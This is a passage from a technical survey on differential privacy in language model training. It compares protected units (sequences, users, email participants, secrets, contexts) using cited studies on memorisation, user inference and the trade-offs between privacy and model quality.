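These figures are pessimistic because the formula has to hold for every mechanism with the same ε and δ, including ones far worse than DP-SGD. Accounting for five copies directly, using the actual noise and sampling rate, gives tighter figures. VaultGemma has roughly 13 billion training sequences, so any one copy has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch, and two copies of the same passage will rarely affect the same training step. But the guarantee still weakens with each added copy, since each gives the model another chance to learn the passage.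 The curator would also have to know the number of copies. Google knows how often it drew each document, but not how many websites quote the same paragraph, each surrounded by different text.

One can test whether the decline matters in practice. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that Google's million samples had missed the passages most at risk. Most passages sampled evenly from a huge collection probably occur only once, and language models almost never memorise such passages even without DP. Diwan and colleagues instead chose 100-token passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They kept only passages whose first 50 tokens have a single continuation anywhere in the Pile, and excluded those that merely repeat themselves or whose first half gives away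 the second. This left 14,460 passages.

VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, or about 1,100 passages. The figures for models trained without DP were higher but not dramatically so:

| Model | Exact | Within 10% | Exact in the best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters, with DP | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
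| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not tested |

When they asked for 75 further tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still completed 4.3% exactly, against 7.8% for Gemma 2.

Diwan and colleagues could not check whether these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, because Google has not published it. Some completions leave little doubt that the text was in the training data. In one, VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that nobody could work out from the first half. Others are less telling, such as the standard code that Apple's software puts into every new iPhone app. That code is not private, and a useful model should be able to reproduce it. The 7.6% therefore measures how much repeated text the model reproduces, not the share of people's secrets that it reveals.

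It is also hard to tell how much of the gap in the table is due to DP. Llama 3.2 is the same size but was trained on different data, while Gemma 2 follows the same recipe but has twice as many parameters, and larger models memorise more. Diwan and colleagues put the reduction at about 30%. That is a modest gain for a guarantee that lowers quality so much, and it fits the calculation above, in which text repeated across many websites may have no formal guarantee left.

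They also tried 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people's public details. The researchers stress that this does not prove memorisation, since they could not tell whether the details had been in the training data. Contact details on public websites are also likely to appear in many places, and a guarantee for each sequence is weakest for repeated text.

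None of these results contradicts Google's, because sequence-level DP protects a passage that occurs once in the training set much more strongly than one that was collected from hundreds of websites. Some repetition also comes from a single person. Someone who mentions the same illness in twelve long forum posts has probably spread it over twelve sequences, even if nobody else has ever written about it. Sinha and McKenna accept that protecting each user would be better where it is clear which data belong to which user.

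## Can the protected unit be a person?

User-level DP treats everything one user wrote as the protected unit, so a single ε covers an illness that the user mentions in twelve forum posts. In practice, though, a "user" is an account, an address or a phone, and much of what matters to a person is in text that other people wrote.

### Everything one user wrote

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, treated two datasets as neighbours if one has all of a user's examples and the other has none of them. They wanted to train models that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard, where people type passwords, private messages and searches. Each typed word contributes to the training, so one user may supply thousands of examples. Covering them all by group privacy would have cost far too much, so McMahan and colleagues changed the training.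 Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a random set of users.
2. For each user, take the current model, train it for several steps on that user's text alone, and record how far the parameters moved.
3. If the total movement is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit.
4. Average the movements, add random noise, and update the shared model.

This method limits the effect of each user, rather than of each example as DP-SGD does. Someone who sent 10,000 messages can change the model no more in a round than someone who sent ten. It also suits federated learning, in which the text stays on people's phones and each phone sends back only its changes to the model.

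McMahan and colleagues tested person-level DP on Reddit posts by 763,430 users, with 1,600 tokens from each. Without DP, their model guessed the next word correctly about 17.5% of the time. With DP at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it did equally well, but each training round needed 5,000 users instead of 100, and the whole training needed about 60 times as much computing. They estimated the DP model's accuracy from a run with the same noise but only 100 users per round, after checking in one case that using fewer users made almost no difference.

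With an ε of 4.6, a 10% suspicion that someone's posts were in the data can rise to at most 92%. With 100 million users and otherwise identical training, ε would fall to 1.2 and the maximum to 27%, because each user would be much less likely to be in any given round. User-level DP is therefore easiest for companies with a very large number of users.

### Recognising a person in a model

A model can give away whose text it learned from even if it never repeats a sentence. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, studied an attacker who has a few texts by a certain person and wants to know whether a company used that person's writing to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new text. The attacker's samples need not have been in the training data. For each sample *x*, the attacker compares the probability that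 the fine-tuned model assigns to it with the probability that a reference model assigns, and then averages over the *m* samples:

score = (1/*m*) · Σ log( p_tuned(*x*) / p_reference(*x*) ).

The reference can be the same model before fine-tuning. A high score means that fine-tuning made the model better at predicting this person's writing, which suggests that the company's training data included some of it. If the company trained only on patients with a rare disease, a high score also suggests to the attacker that this person has the disease.

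Kandpal and colleagues ran the attack on models trained with Reddit comments, news articles and Enron emails, and it sometimes succeeded almost perfectly. They proved that, for idealised models that reproduce their training distribution exactly, a person's expected score is at most their share of the training data times a measure of how unusual their writing is. Heavy contributors and people with a distinctive style are therefore the most exposed. Adding a shared feature, such as an email signature, to all of a person's texts improved the attack by up to 40% on a standard measure.

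Example-level DP helped only partly. It limits how far each email can move the model, but a thousand emails with the same signature all move it in the same direction. Capping the number of texts per person also helped, but it discards data, which is practical only for a company with many users. User-level DP limits the attack directly, since the attacker is trying to learn whether one user's data were present.

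### Google's keyboard

McMahan and colleagues' proof relies on choosing users at random, which Google could not do with real phones. A phone takes part in training only when it is charging and on an unmetered network, so Google has little control over which phones are available. As a result, Google could not state an ε for its early keyboard models, even though it trained them with clipping and noise.

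Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google solved this for Gboard, its keyboard app. Their algorithm adds noise in each round and cancels some of it in later rounds. Its guarantee depends on how many times one phone takes part and how many rounds pass between its turns, and doesn't need random sampling. A timer on each phone enforces the gap. For Spanish, a 24-hour timer kept a phone's turns at least 313 rounds apart.

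The maximum gap is shorter for smaller languages because fewer phones are available. Each round used at least 6,500 phones, so with a million phones Google would run out of fresh ones after at most 153 rounds, and the gap can't be longer than that. Xu and colleagues estimate that between 0.8 million and 16.6 million phones were available, depending on the model.

Google launched its first keyboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish, in February 2022, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). By 2023 it had more than twenty, and it required DP for every new neural language model in the keyboard. Google states the guarantees as values of ρ, from a related definition. A standard formula converts them:

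ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and leaving δ aside in the last column, this gives:

| Keyboard models | ρ | ε at most | Highest a 10% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest guarantee | 0.2 | 4.5 | 91% |
| First Spanish model | 0.81 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Weakest guarantee | 2 | 15.6 | Almost 100% |

The weakest of these guarantees is poor by the usual rule that ε should be below ten, and even the strongest allows a suspicion to become near-certainty. They still cover everything a phone contributed to training, which can be much more than VaultGemma's unit of 1,024 tokens. The models are tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters compared with VaultGemma's billion. Google first trained them on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training, but the guarantee doesn't protect the people who wrote those pages.

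Google has reached a much smaller ε for a simpler task. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports ε = 0.315 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for finding words that Americans often type but the keyboard's vocabulary lacks. At that ε, a 10% suspicion could rise only to about 13%. The method applies local DP to the words users contribute, then combines them anonymously. But a list of popular new words contains far less information than a language model, so this result doesn't show that Google could train its keyboard models at the same ε.

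### The cost in data and accuracy

User-level DP reduces model quality more for companies with fewer users. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 240,000 Enron emails, treating all emails from one sender's address as the privacy unit. The median sender had written two emails and the busiest 5,049. Example-level DP with ε = 1 per email would give the median sender a combined ε of 2 and the busiest a combined ε of 5,049, so the busiest sender would get far weaker protection.

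They compared two ways of giving every sender the same guarantee. The simpler method keeps at most *k* emails per sender and trains with ordinary DP-SGD, adding enough noise to hide *k* emails at once. The other method, which resembles McMahan's, picks random senders in each step, averages the gradients of a few texts from each, and clips each sender's average.

A larger *k* allows more emails per sender, which provides more varied text but requires more noise to hide them. When the simpler method kept random emails from each sender, the best limit was five at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8. Ten was the highest limit tried, and it still included only ten of the busiest sender's 5,049 emails. Sampling senders did slightly better, probably because it could draw different emails each time. Chua and colleagues report that a study by Charles and colleagues, on larger collections of news and posts from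 the programming site StackOverflow, also found that sampling users usually beats relying on group privacy.

The table gives the results of sampling senders in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In the second collection, summaries of books, the unit was one book:

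| ε for each sender or book | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |

Introducing DP at ε = 8 caused most of the damage to the email model, adding almost ten points, and tightening ε to 1 added five more. GPT-2 is old and small, and stronger models may lose less. On the other hand, the Enron collection has about 18,000 senders, and many organisations would have fewer, which could make the loss larger.

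In theory, a user who writes a lot is easier to protect, since the average of many texts varies less than a single text. Chua and colleagues tested an algorithm by Asi and Liu that uses this idea and adds less noise when most users' average gradients are close together. It would have helped only if these averages had been about ten times closer than they were. The proof that the algorithm is optimal assumes that the texts are independent draws from one distribution, but people write about different things in different ways.

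Gupta, Guzmán and Ullah (2026), in *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains*, calculate how many users a curator needs to learn a Markov chain accurately. A Markov chain is a very simple model that predicts the next item in a sequence from the current one alone, like a language model that looks back only one word. Part of the number of users needed depends on both privacy and accuracy. Making every user's sequence 100 times longer divides this part by 100 when the protected unit is one item. When the unit is one user, with their whole sequence, it divides this part by only 10, and only once the sequences are long enough.

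Newer training methods don't always treat the user as the protected unit. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) train a model by rewarding correct answers to problems that may be confidential. They protect each problem separately at ε = 8. On two collections of mathematics problems, the model kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from training without DP. They note that the guarantee is weaker for a person who contributes several problems. By the group privacy formula, three problems would give a combined ε of 24, which offers almost no protection.

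### Accounts are not people

These studies define a "user" by whatever label the data carry. The label was the sender's address for the Enron emails, the website for Kandpal's news articles, and the book for the book summaries, because that collection didn't name the authors. The keyboard guarantees apply to phones. Someone with two accounts or two phones counts as two units, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per unit becomes ε = 2 for that person.

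If a couple shares one email address, both people's messages are in one unit, and that unit's guarantee covers each of them at full strength. The guarantee is weaker for a person whose text is divided among several units, and a curator often can't tell when this has happened. Linking a work address to a private one takes information that the company may not have and perhaps should not collect.

Even if each account were matched to a person, that person's unit would still leave out the messages other people sent them. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) give the example of an email in which Alice writes, "Hi Bob, I hope your recovery from surgery is going well." If each email belongs only to its sender, the sentence about Bob's surgery is in Alice's unit, and Bob's guarantee does not cover it.

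### Sharing an email among its readers

Ganesh and colleagues therefore attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients, which gives multi-attribution DP. They model the emails as a network in which people are points and each email is a link joining everyone on it. Unlike in an ordinary network, a link can join more than two points, so an email to five people joins six.

Two collections are neighbours if they have the same people and the same links, and differ only in the text of emails that involve one person. Ganesh and colleagues call this fixed-graph DP because the network stays the same while the text changes. A company could tell Alice that someone with the model would learn nearly the same things if every email she sent or received had contained completely different text. This would hold even if all those emails repeated the same secret.

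Fixed-graph DP protects what the emails said, but not who wrote to whom. If Alice and a divorce lawyer exchanged forty emails, it doesn't hide that they were in touch. Node-level DP, a stronger definition, compares the collection with one without Alice and all her emails, so it would also hide the contact. It is much harder to achieve because one person may be linked to thousands of emails.

### Five emails, four people

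To train under fixed-graph DP, the curator first selects emails so that no person is on more than *k* of them. Ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to hide any *k* emails then gives everyone the promised ε. In the example that Ganesh and colleagues use, four people exchange five emails and the limit is two per person. Call the people Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dana:

| Email | People on it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
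| AB | Alice, Bob | Yes |
| BC | Bob, Charlie | Yes |
| BD | Bob, Dana | No, because Bob already has two |
| CD | Charlie, Dana | Yes |
| ABC | Alice, Bob, Charlie | No, because Bob and Charlie already have two |

Bob and Charlie are each on two of the kept emails, and Alice and Dana are each on one. No selection could keep four emails. Each person can be on at most two, so the four people can fill at most eight places. Every email fills at least two places, so keeping four would require the four two-person emails, and Bob is on three of those, which exceeds his limit.

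The best selection is easy to find for five emails but not for a large collection. Under the older rule, where each email has one owner, the curator simply keeps *k* emails from each sender. Ganesh and colleagues prove that the new problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Their proof shows that a fast method for selecting emails would also solve another hard problem, which is to invite as many guests as possible when certain pairs refuse to meet. Each guest becomes an email, and each hostile pair becomes a person who is on both of that pair's emails. If each person may be on only one kept email, the curator can never keep both emails of a hostile pair, so the largest selection of emails gives the longest possible guest list.

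They use a greedy method instead. It sorts the emails by how many people are on them, fewest first, and goes down the list once, keeping each email unless somebody on it has reached the limit. The table above follows this order.

The same table shows why node-level DP is difficult. If Alice is removed, AB and ABC disappear. Bob then has room for BD, so the method keeps BC, BD and CD. BD enters the training data because Alice left, even though she was never on it. A guarantee for Alice would have to hide that change as well as the loss of her own emails, and in a large collection, removing one person could change many selections. Fixed-graph DP avoids the problem because the selection depends only on who is on each email, so changing the text of Alice's emails doesn't affect it. Ganesh and colleagues think that realistic attacks on this gap are unlikely, but leave the question open.

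### How well the greedy method works

They tested the method on 1.9 million arXiv abstracts, attributing each to all its authors. With a limit of two abstracts per author, the greedy method kept 370,019, and the largest possible selection had 374,663. With a limit of three, it kept 475,831 of a possible 482,128. Both results are almost 99% of the maximum, so the difficulty of finding the best selection hardly matters here. Their exact solver did not finish for limits above three.

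The limit itself does much more harm. Even the best selection keeps only about a fifth of the abstracts at a limit of two, and about a quarter at three. The remaining abstracts are also unrepresentative, because the method tends to select those with few authors. When Ganesh and colleagues ignored the limit and trained on a random selection of the same size with the same noise, the model did noticeably better. The greedy selection reduced accuracy about as much as dividing ε by 1.4 or more would.

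The obvious remedy, keeping more abstracts with many authors, leaves fewer abstracts overall and so makes the noise proportionally larger. For the abstracts, this loss always outweighed the gain. It worked better to go through the list again and let an abstract enter twice, as long as none of its authors exceeded the limit. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that reducing the noise should come first when training this sort of model.

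The experiment used a very small model and values of ε from 4 to 64, most of which give no useful guarantee, so it provides little evidence of how much strong protection would reduce a model's performance. Emails are also likely to be spread less evenly across people than abstracts are, since a manager may be on thousands of them and a trainee on ten. In experiments with artificial data, Ganesh and colleagues found that an uneven spread leaves the curator with fewer examples.

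### Following a secret through the network

Suppose Alice tells Bob a secret in email AB, such as news of her divorce, and Bob repeats it to Charlie in email BC. Alice's own guarantee doesn't cover BC because she isn't on it. Treating Alice and Bob as a group covers both emails at twice the individual ε, as it would if each email belonged only to its sender. But Bob is on both emails, so his guarantee alone covers them at the individual ε and protects Alice's secret better than her own guarantee does.

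In general, find the smallest set of people such that every kept email with the secret has at least one of them on it. The bound on what the model can reveal about the secret is the individual ε times the size of that set, and δ grows too. The route that the secret takes therefore matters more than how many people know it. With ε = 1 for each person, and assuming that the curator keeps all the emails, the combined values are:

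| How the secret travels | Emails | Smallest set of people | Combined ε | If each email belongs only to its sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice tells Bob, who tells Charlie | 2 | Bob | 1 | 2 |
| Charlie then tells Dana | 3 | Bob and Charlie | 2 | 3 |
| Nine people pass it along a chain | 8 | Every second person | 4 | 8 |
| Bob tells 50 colleagues one at a time | 50 | Bob | 1 | 1 |
| 50 separate pairs discuss it | 50 | One from each pair | 50 | 50 |

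Counting the recipients can halve the combined ε when people pass a secret along, but it doesn't help when many separate conversations mention the secret. The limit on emails per person also helps. If the limit is two, at most two of Bob's 50 emails reach the model.

Nobody can tell Alice which row describes her. The curator knows who is on each email but not which emails contain her secret, and Alice doesn't know whom Bob has told. The number of emails containing her secret depends on other people's conversations, so the company can honestly give her an ε only for the emails she sent or received.

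### People who are only written about

The Enron employee's wife neither sent nor received the email in which her spouse gave a colleague her social security number, so multi-attribution still gives her no unit. Federated learning researchers have defined a unit for people like her. When several hospitals train one model together without exchanging their records, the hospitals are usually called the "users", and one patient may have records at three of them. Subject-level DP takes as its unit all the records about one person, whichever organisation holds them.

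*Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) showed that such people are at risk. The attacker has some data about a person and wants to know whether any of the organisations trained on that person's records. On a collection of handwriting, the attack scored as high as 0.8, where 1 is perfect, after the attacker learned the true answer for only five people. Training together exposed people more than training separately, and about as much as pooling the organisations' records. DP reduced the leakage but made the model less accurate. The attack was weaker on a collection of Shakespeare's text, where the subjects' data were almost identical.

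A later attack goes further by identifying which organisations hold a person's data. Li, Arazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, report an average accuracy of up to 88% over 50 people. Subject-level DP at ε = 22 cut the attack's accuracy by 36% and the model's usefulness by 20%. An ε of 22 guarantees practically no privacy, so any protection in that experiment came from the noise working better in practice than the formal guarantee.

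Group privacy gives a weak guarantee to a person whose records are scattered across organisations. In *ULDP-FL*, Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) start from ε = 2.85 for one record and, using a general-purpose conversion with a fixed δ, calculate an ε of about 2,100 for someone with 32 records. They instead divide the clipping limit among the organisations, so that a patient's records at three hospitals together move the model no further than the limit allows. This requires the hospitals to know which records belong to the same patient, and Kato and colleagues assume that somebody has already matched the records and given each person one shared ID.

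Hospital records have a field for the patient's name, but a curator labeling a folder of emails would have to read them, find every mention of every person, and decide which mentions refer to the same individual. Those mentions include pronouns, nicknames and remarks such as Bob's question about custody. Current language models could do much of this, but small errors add up. If a program finds 95% of mentions and its errors are independent, it finds all 20 mentions of one person only about 36% of the time. A missed mention weakens that person's protection but doesn't remove it, because the email is still protected as data of its sender and recipients, and their ε is added to the person's own.

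With such labels, fixed-graph DP could in principle cover people who are only written about. The curator would attach Alice to BC because it is about her, and her guarantee would then cover both emails. But the method's mathematics relies on choosing emails without looking at their text. The sender and recipients are in the header, so changing the text doesn't change them. If the labels come from the text, replacing an email about Alice with one about the weather changes the network and therefore the selection of emails. That brings back the difficulty of node-level DP.

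The limit on emails per person would also discard far more data. If 5,000 emails mention a chief executive and the limit is ten, the curator has to drop 4,990 of them, along with everything they contain about other people and subjects. The list of labels would itself be dangerous, since it would show, for each person, every email that mentions them.

A curator would also have to exempt some people from protection. If a model changes only slightly when someone replaces all the text about one person, it can't reliably name the president. Somebody would therefore have to decide which people are public, and which facts about them are. A president's election is public but their medical history may not be, so a unit that contains everything written about a president is the right size for protecting the medical history but too large for the election.

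## Can the protected unit be the secret itself?

"Secret-level" DP, which treats each secret as its own unit, would protect a president's medical history but not the fact of their election. A single ε would cover Alice's divorce, whether she, Bob or fifty colleagues had written about it.

Brown and colleagues see protecting the secret itself as the ideal, but object that it requires the judgement about secrets that DP was meant to avoid. The objection is less serious the better someone can make that judgement, and several groups have tried since 2021.

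### Marking the private words

*Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that most words in most texts are not private. In "My SSN is 123-45-6789", only the number needs protection. Adding noise to everything the model learns from the sentence also makes the model worse at learning how people write.

Selective DP relies on a policy function F, which labels each token in a record as private or not. F could be a simple search for digits or a neural network. Two datasets D and D′ are F-neighbours if they differ in one record, and the two versions of that record differ in tokens that F labels private. A training method satisfies selective DP if the usual (ε, δ) inequality holds for all F-neighbours.

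Replacing "My ID is 123" with "My ID is 456" produces a neighbouring dataset, but replacing "Hello there" with "Hi there" does not, so the model may reveal which greeting somebody used.

The training alternates between ordinary steps on the unmarked tokens and DP-SGD steps on the marked ones. Shi and colleagues used a recurrent network, which processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Once the network has processed an ID number, the summary contains information about it, and the next ordinary step would use that information without any noise. They therefore clip the summary and add noise to it as well.

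They tested the method on Wikipedia articles, where they treated every digit as private, and on invented customer-service chats, where names, addresses and order numbers were private. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better:

| Text | Share of tokens marked | No DP | Selective DP | DP-SGD on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.8% | 61 | 160 (ε = 4.9) | 306 (ε = 4.9) |
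| Customer-service chats | 18.3% | 3.1 | 10.4 (ε = 2.7) | 11.8 (ε = 2.5) |

Selective DP roughly halved the perplexity on Wikipedia, although the model was still far worse than one trained without DP. On the chats, where F marked more of the text, selective DP helped much less.

Another experiment with GPT-2 shows the same pattern. Perplexity was 20.5 without DP and 27.1 with DP-SGD on all tokens. Selective DP reached 22.6 when F marked names, dates, places and similar items (about 16% of tokens), but only 25.6 when F also marked subjects, objects and pronouns (about 35%). Shi and colleagues call the second policy contextual, but it selects tokens by grammar, so it would mark both "divorce" in "she's getting a divorce" and "sandwich" in "she's getting a sandwich".

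Selective DP also falls short of the secret-level ideal, because it protects the sensitive parts of each record separately. F-neighbours differ in one record, so if Alice, Bob and Charlie each have a record that mentions the divorce, the combined ε for the three records is three times the ε for one, even if F marks every relevant word.

### When the marking is wrong

Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, argue that selective DP fails if F, the function that marks secrets, misses one. Training then treats that secret as ordinary text and adds no noise, so no finite ε covers it. They also argue that selective DP training is unnecessary if F misses nothing, because the curator can replace every marked token with a blank. The model then never sees the secrets, which gives selective DP with ε = 0 and no noise.

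The second half of the argument is less damaging than the first. Shi and colleagues point out that a model trained on blanks learns nothing about the marked tokens, whereas selective DP lets it learn, for example, that American social security numbers have the pattern XXX-XX-XXXX. In their GPT-2 experiment with the wider policy, training on blanks alone gave a perplexity of 38.7, which fell to 25.6 after further training on the original text with DP-SGD. So even with a perfect F, noise is still useful because it allows this further training, which improves the model but not the protection.

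Both groups tested what happens to a missed secret by planting ID numbers in the training data. Shi and colleagues found that a missed number was highly exposed once the model had learned the text well. When the model had learned it only moderately well, selective DP exposed the number less than blanks did. Zhao and colleagues planted ten six-digit numbers, 20 times each, and varied the share of secrets that F missed. Whenever that share was above zero, selective DP exposed the numbers about as badly as training without protection.

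Their repair begins with a new definition, which they call confidentiality. It compares a dataset that contains a secret *x* with the same dataset after a blank has replaced *x*, and it gives each secret its own ε. It hides what the secret was but not that there was one. The training has four steps:

1. Remove repeated sentences, keeping the first copy.
2. Run a detector and replace whatever it marks with a blank.
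3. Put every sentence that contains a blank into a private set, along with every sentence that a second, much more cautious detector finds suspicious. The rest form a public set.
4. Train on the public set in the ordinary way and on the private set with DP-SGD.

A secret that the first detector misses still gets noise if the second detector catches it. If no good cautious detector exists, the curator can put every sentence in the private set, which amounts to sentence-level DP after an attempt to blank out the secrets.

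The blanks also strengthen the guarantee on average. Suppose that DP-SGD provides ε and the first detector misses a share γ of secrets. For a secret drawn at random, the effective value is

ln(1 + γ·(e^ε − 1)).

If the detector misses 10% of secrets (γ = 10%), training with ε = 1 gives an effective ε of about 0.16, so a 10% suspicion could rise to 11.5%, rather than the 23% that ε = 1 alone would allow. The limit is lower because the detector removes the secret before training nine times out of ten, which makes the two datasets being compared identical.

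This average understates the risk for someone whose secrets are hard to detect. Detectors tend to miss the same kinds of text every time, so a person whose friends only hint at her illness may have a γ near 100%, which gives her the full ε of 1. Secrets that both detectors miss end up in the public set with no protection, and the theorem adds their share to δ. If the cautious detector misses 1% of secrets, δ is at least 0.01, which is far too large.

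In the experiments, the repaired method kept the exposure of the planted numbers near zero even when the first detector missed half of the secrets. Step 1 probably contributed to this result, because the 20 copies of each number were in identical sentences, which is rare for real mentions of a secret.

### Better noise, same marking

Work in 2025 mostly changed where noise is added. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) concentrates noise on the gradients of sensitive tokens. *SA-ADP* (2025) adjusts the noise to how sensitive each token is, and reports an ε about 75% lower than that of ordinary DP-SGD while keeping about 99% of the quality of a model trained without DP.

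The results for *SA-ADP* differ by dataset. On one, heavy uniform noise reduced accuracy to about 6%, while *SA-ADP* kept it at 77%, the same as without DP. On another, every method scored about 97.7%, including ordinary DP-SGD, so there was no accuracy loss for targeted noise to prevent. The ε values are also hard to compare, because DP-SGD's covers a whole training example and *SA-ADP*'s depends on a judgement about which tokens matter.

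*DP-Fusion* (2025) applies the protection when the model is used rather than during training. For example, a hospital might let a chatbot consult old patient records when it answers questions about symptoms. The method limits how much the marked tokens in those records can influence the reply. This suits documents that change often, since nobody has to retrain the model. But someone must mark the tokens, and the method doesn't limit the influence of any they miss.

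### A company's own list

Arun Ganesh and Brendan McMahan, who had worked on multi-attribution DP, helped to develop a definition much closer to the secret-level ideal. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, imagine a trading company that trains a code-completion model on its own code. All employees will use the model, but each team's trading strategies are secret from the others. The company supplies three things:

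- a list of its secrets
- a record of which training examples contain which secrets
- a rule for when two versions of an example differ only in a given secret

If the protected unit is the secret, two datasets are neighbours when they differ only in one secret, however many examples contain it. A strategy described in 80 files is one unit, even if colleagues wrote some of them. The guarantee hides what the secret is, but not that it exists or which files contain it, much as fixed-graph DP hides the content of emails but not who sent or received them.

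The company also chooses how strongly to protect each secret, using two probabilities instead of ε. If an adversary initially gives no candidate for the secret a probability above *p*, then after seeing the model, they guess the secret correctly with probability at most *r*. The company can set a low *r* for a trading strategy and a higher one for a file of routine utilities.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that the company can accept weaker protection than a hospital owes its patients, because it owns both the data and the model. In their experiment, *p* was one in ten billion and *r* was between one in 5,000 and one in 1,000, so a correct guess could become up to ten million times as likely. That is a factor of about e^16, far beyond any usual ε, yet the adversary would still fail at least 999 times out of 1,000. This protection is sensible for a password or a long algorithm. It does little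 for a question with two possible answers, such as whether Alice is getting divorced, because *p* is then at least a half.

Some secrets occur much more often than others, and the most frequent would determine how much noise is needed for all of them. Ganesh and colleagues therefore give each example a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how often training uses it. They make the total weight as large as possible while keeping the combined weight of the examples that contain each secret within a limit. The limit is higher for secrets that the company is more willing to risk. They tested this on abstracts of scientific papers, with 100,000 fairly rare words standing in for secrets. The weighting cut the necessary noise to about an eighth of what using every example equally required, and it reduced the model's error on new text by about 7.5%.

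A single word is the easiest kind of secret to find, because a search finds every occurrence. Ganesh and colleagues call identifying real secrets "perhaps the most challenging part" of using their definition, and they did not test it, since nobody can publish a dataset of real business secrets. They note that in user-level DP an account name can identify the owner, while deciding what counts as a secret is more subjective. For code, they suggest clues such as which files import a secret library and which employees have edited it. Emails offer fewer clues, but a company could start with the people and project names involved in a merger.

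This partly answers Brown and colleagues. A guarantee for whole secrets is no harder to state than one for users, once somebody supplies the list of secrets and the record of where each one occurs. But Brown and colleagues doubted that anybody could supply these for ordinary conversation, and the experiment does not address that doubt.

### Letting the context choose ε

Benthall and Cummings keep the usual unit and ask how strongly to protect it, which DP does not specify. Early theoretical papers suggested an ε of 0.1 or 0.01, and practitioners now prefer values from about 1 to 8, but neither choice is based on what people expect in a particular setting.

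Benthall and Cummings add a sixth parameter, the transmission property, to the five parameters of contextual integrity. It describes what an algorithm does to the information on its way to the recipient, such as "with DP at ε = 2" or "with no protection". It differs from the transmission principle, which is a social condition such as consent. The same flow of medical statistics from a hospital to the public might be appropriate at ε = 1 and a breach at ε = 20.

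They apply this to the American census, which publishes detailed population counts so states can redraw voting districts. The law forbids publishing anything that identifies a person. Before 2020, the Census Bureau protected people by swapping some details between records. It then changed to DP, partly because its researchers had found they could re-identify most Americans despite the swapping.

The five original parameters cannot distinguish the two methods, because the sender, subjects, recipients, information and legal conditions are all the same. The sixth lets us ask whether each method meets the law's two purposes. Benthall and Cummings cite research suggesting that swapping cannot provide both accuracy and confidentiality. They say that DP with a reasonably small ε protects people's identities, and that the remaining dispute is about accuracy. The counts would be useless for drawing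 districts if ε were zero, and an infinite ε would break the law.

They leave the choice of ε for particular contexts to future work. They also concede that society has few settled expectations about DP, since many people do not understand how it works. Most contexts where a curator would need a norm about ε may therefore not have one yet.

The census is an easier case than a folder of emails because each person's answers are easy to separate. In emails, a stricter ε for each user helps protect a secret that a few people share, but does little for one that 300 journalists share.

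A language model also has many recipients. The census tables go to everybody, so one ε can suit the whole release. But a company's model uses the same parameters to answer an employee, her manager and her clients, and a fact may be appropriate for only some of them, so the curator would have to choose ε for the least appropriate recipient.

### PIMENTO

In PIMENTO, a 2026 system for questioning collections of text, the recipient changes which datasets count as neighbours. Sadia and colleagues designed it for organisations such as hospitals, whose researchers might want to know how many patients got worse after starting a new HIV drug. It works as follows:

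1. Existing software reads the doctors' notes and fills in the tables of a database, such as patients, visits and diagnoses.
2. A language model translates the hospital's privacy policy into database queries that select what a given person may see for a given purpose.
3. When somebody asks a question in ordinary English, a language model translates it into a query too.
4. PIMENTO releases exact information that the policy allows the person to see, a noisy count that covers everybody, or a combination of the two.

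The language model translates the policy in advance, and ordinary database software applies it. A lawyer can therefore inspect the rules before anyone uses them, and nobody can get an exception by wording a question cleverly. If the policy hides HIV status and the database records that certain diagnoses imply it, PIMENTO also hides those diagnoses. A similar rule could connect custody with divorce, if someone had written it into the database.

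To combine the policy with DP, Sadia and colleagues define contextual DP. Let A_c(D) be the information in database D that the policy allows the asker to see in context *c*, which includes who is asking and why. Two databases are contextual neighbours if they are ordinary neighbours and

A_c(D) = A_c(D′).

The usual (ε, δ) inequality then has to hold only for contextual neighbours, because there is no point in adding noise to hide information from a doctor who is allowed to look it up.

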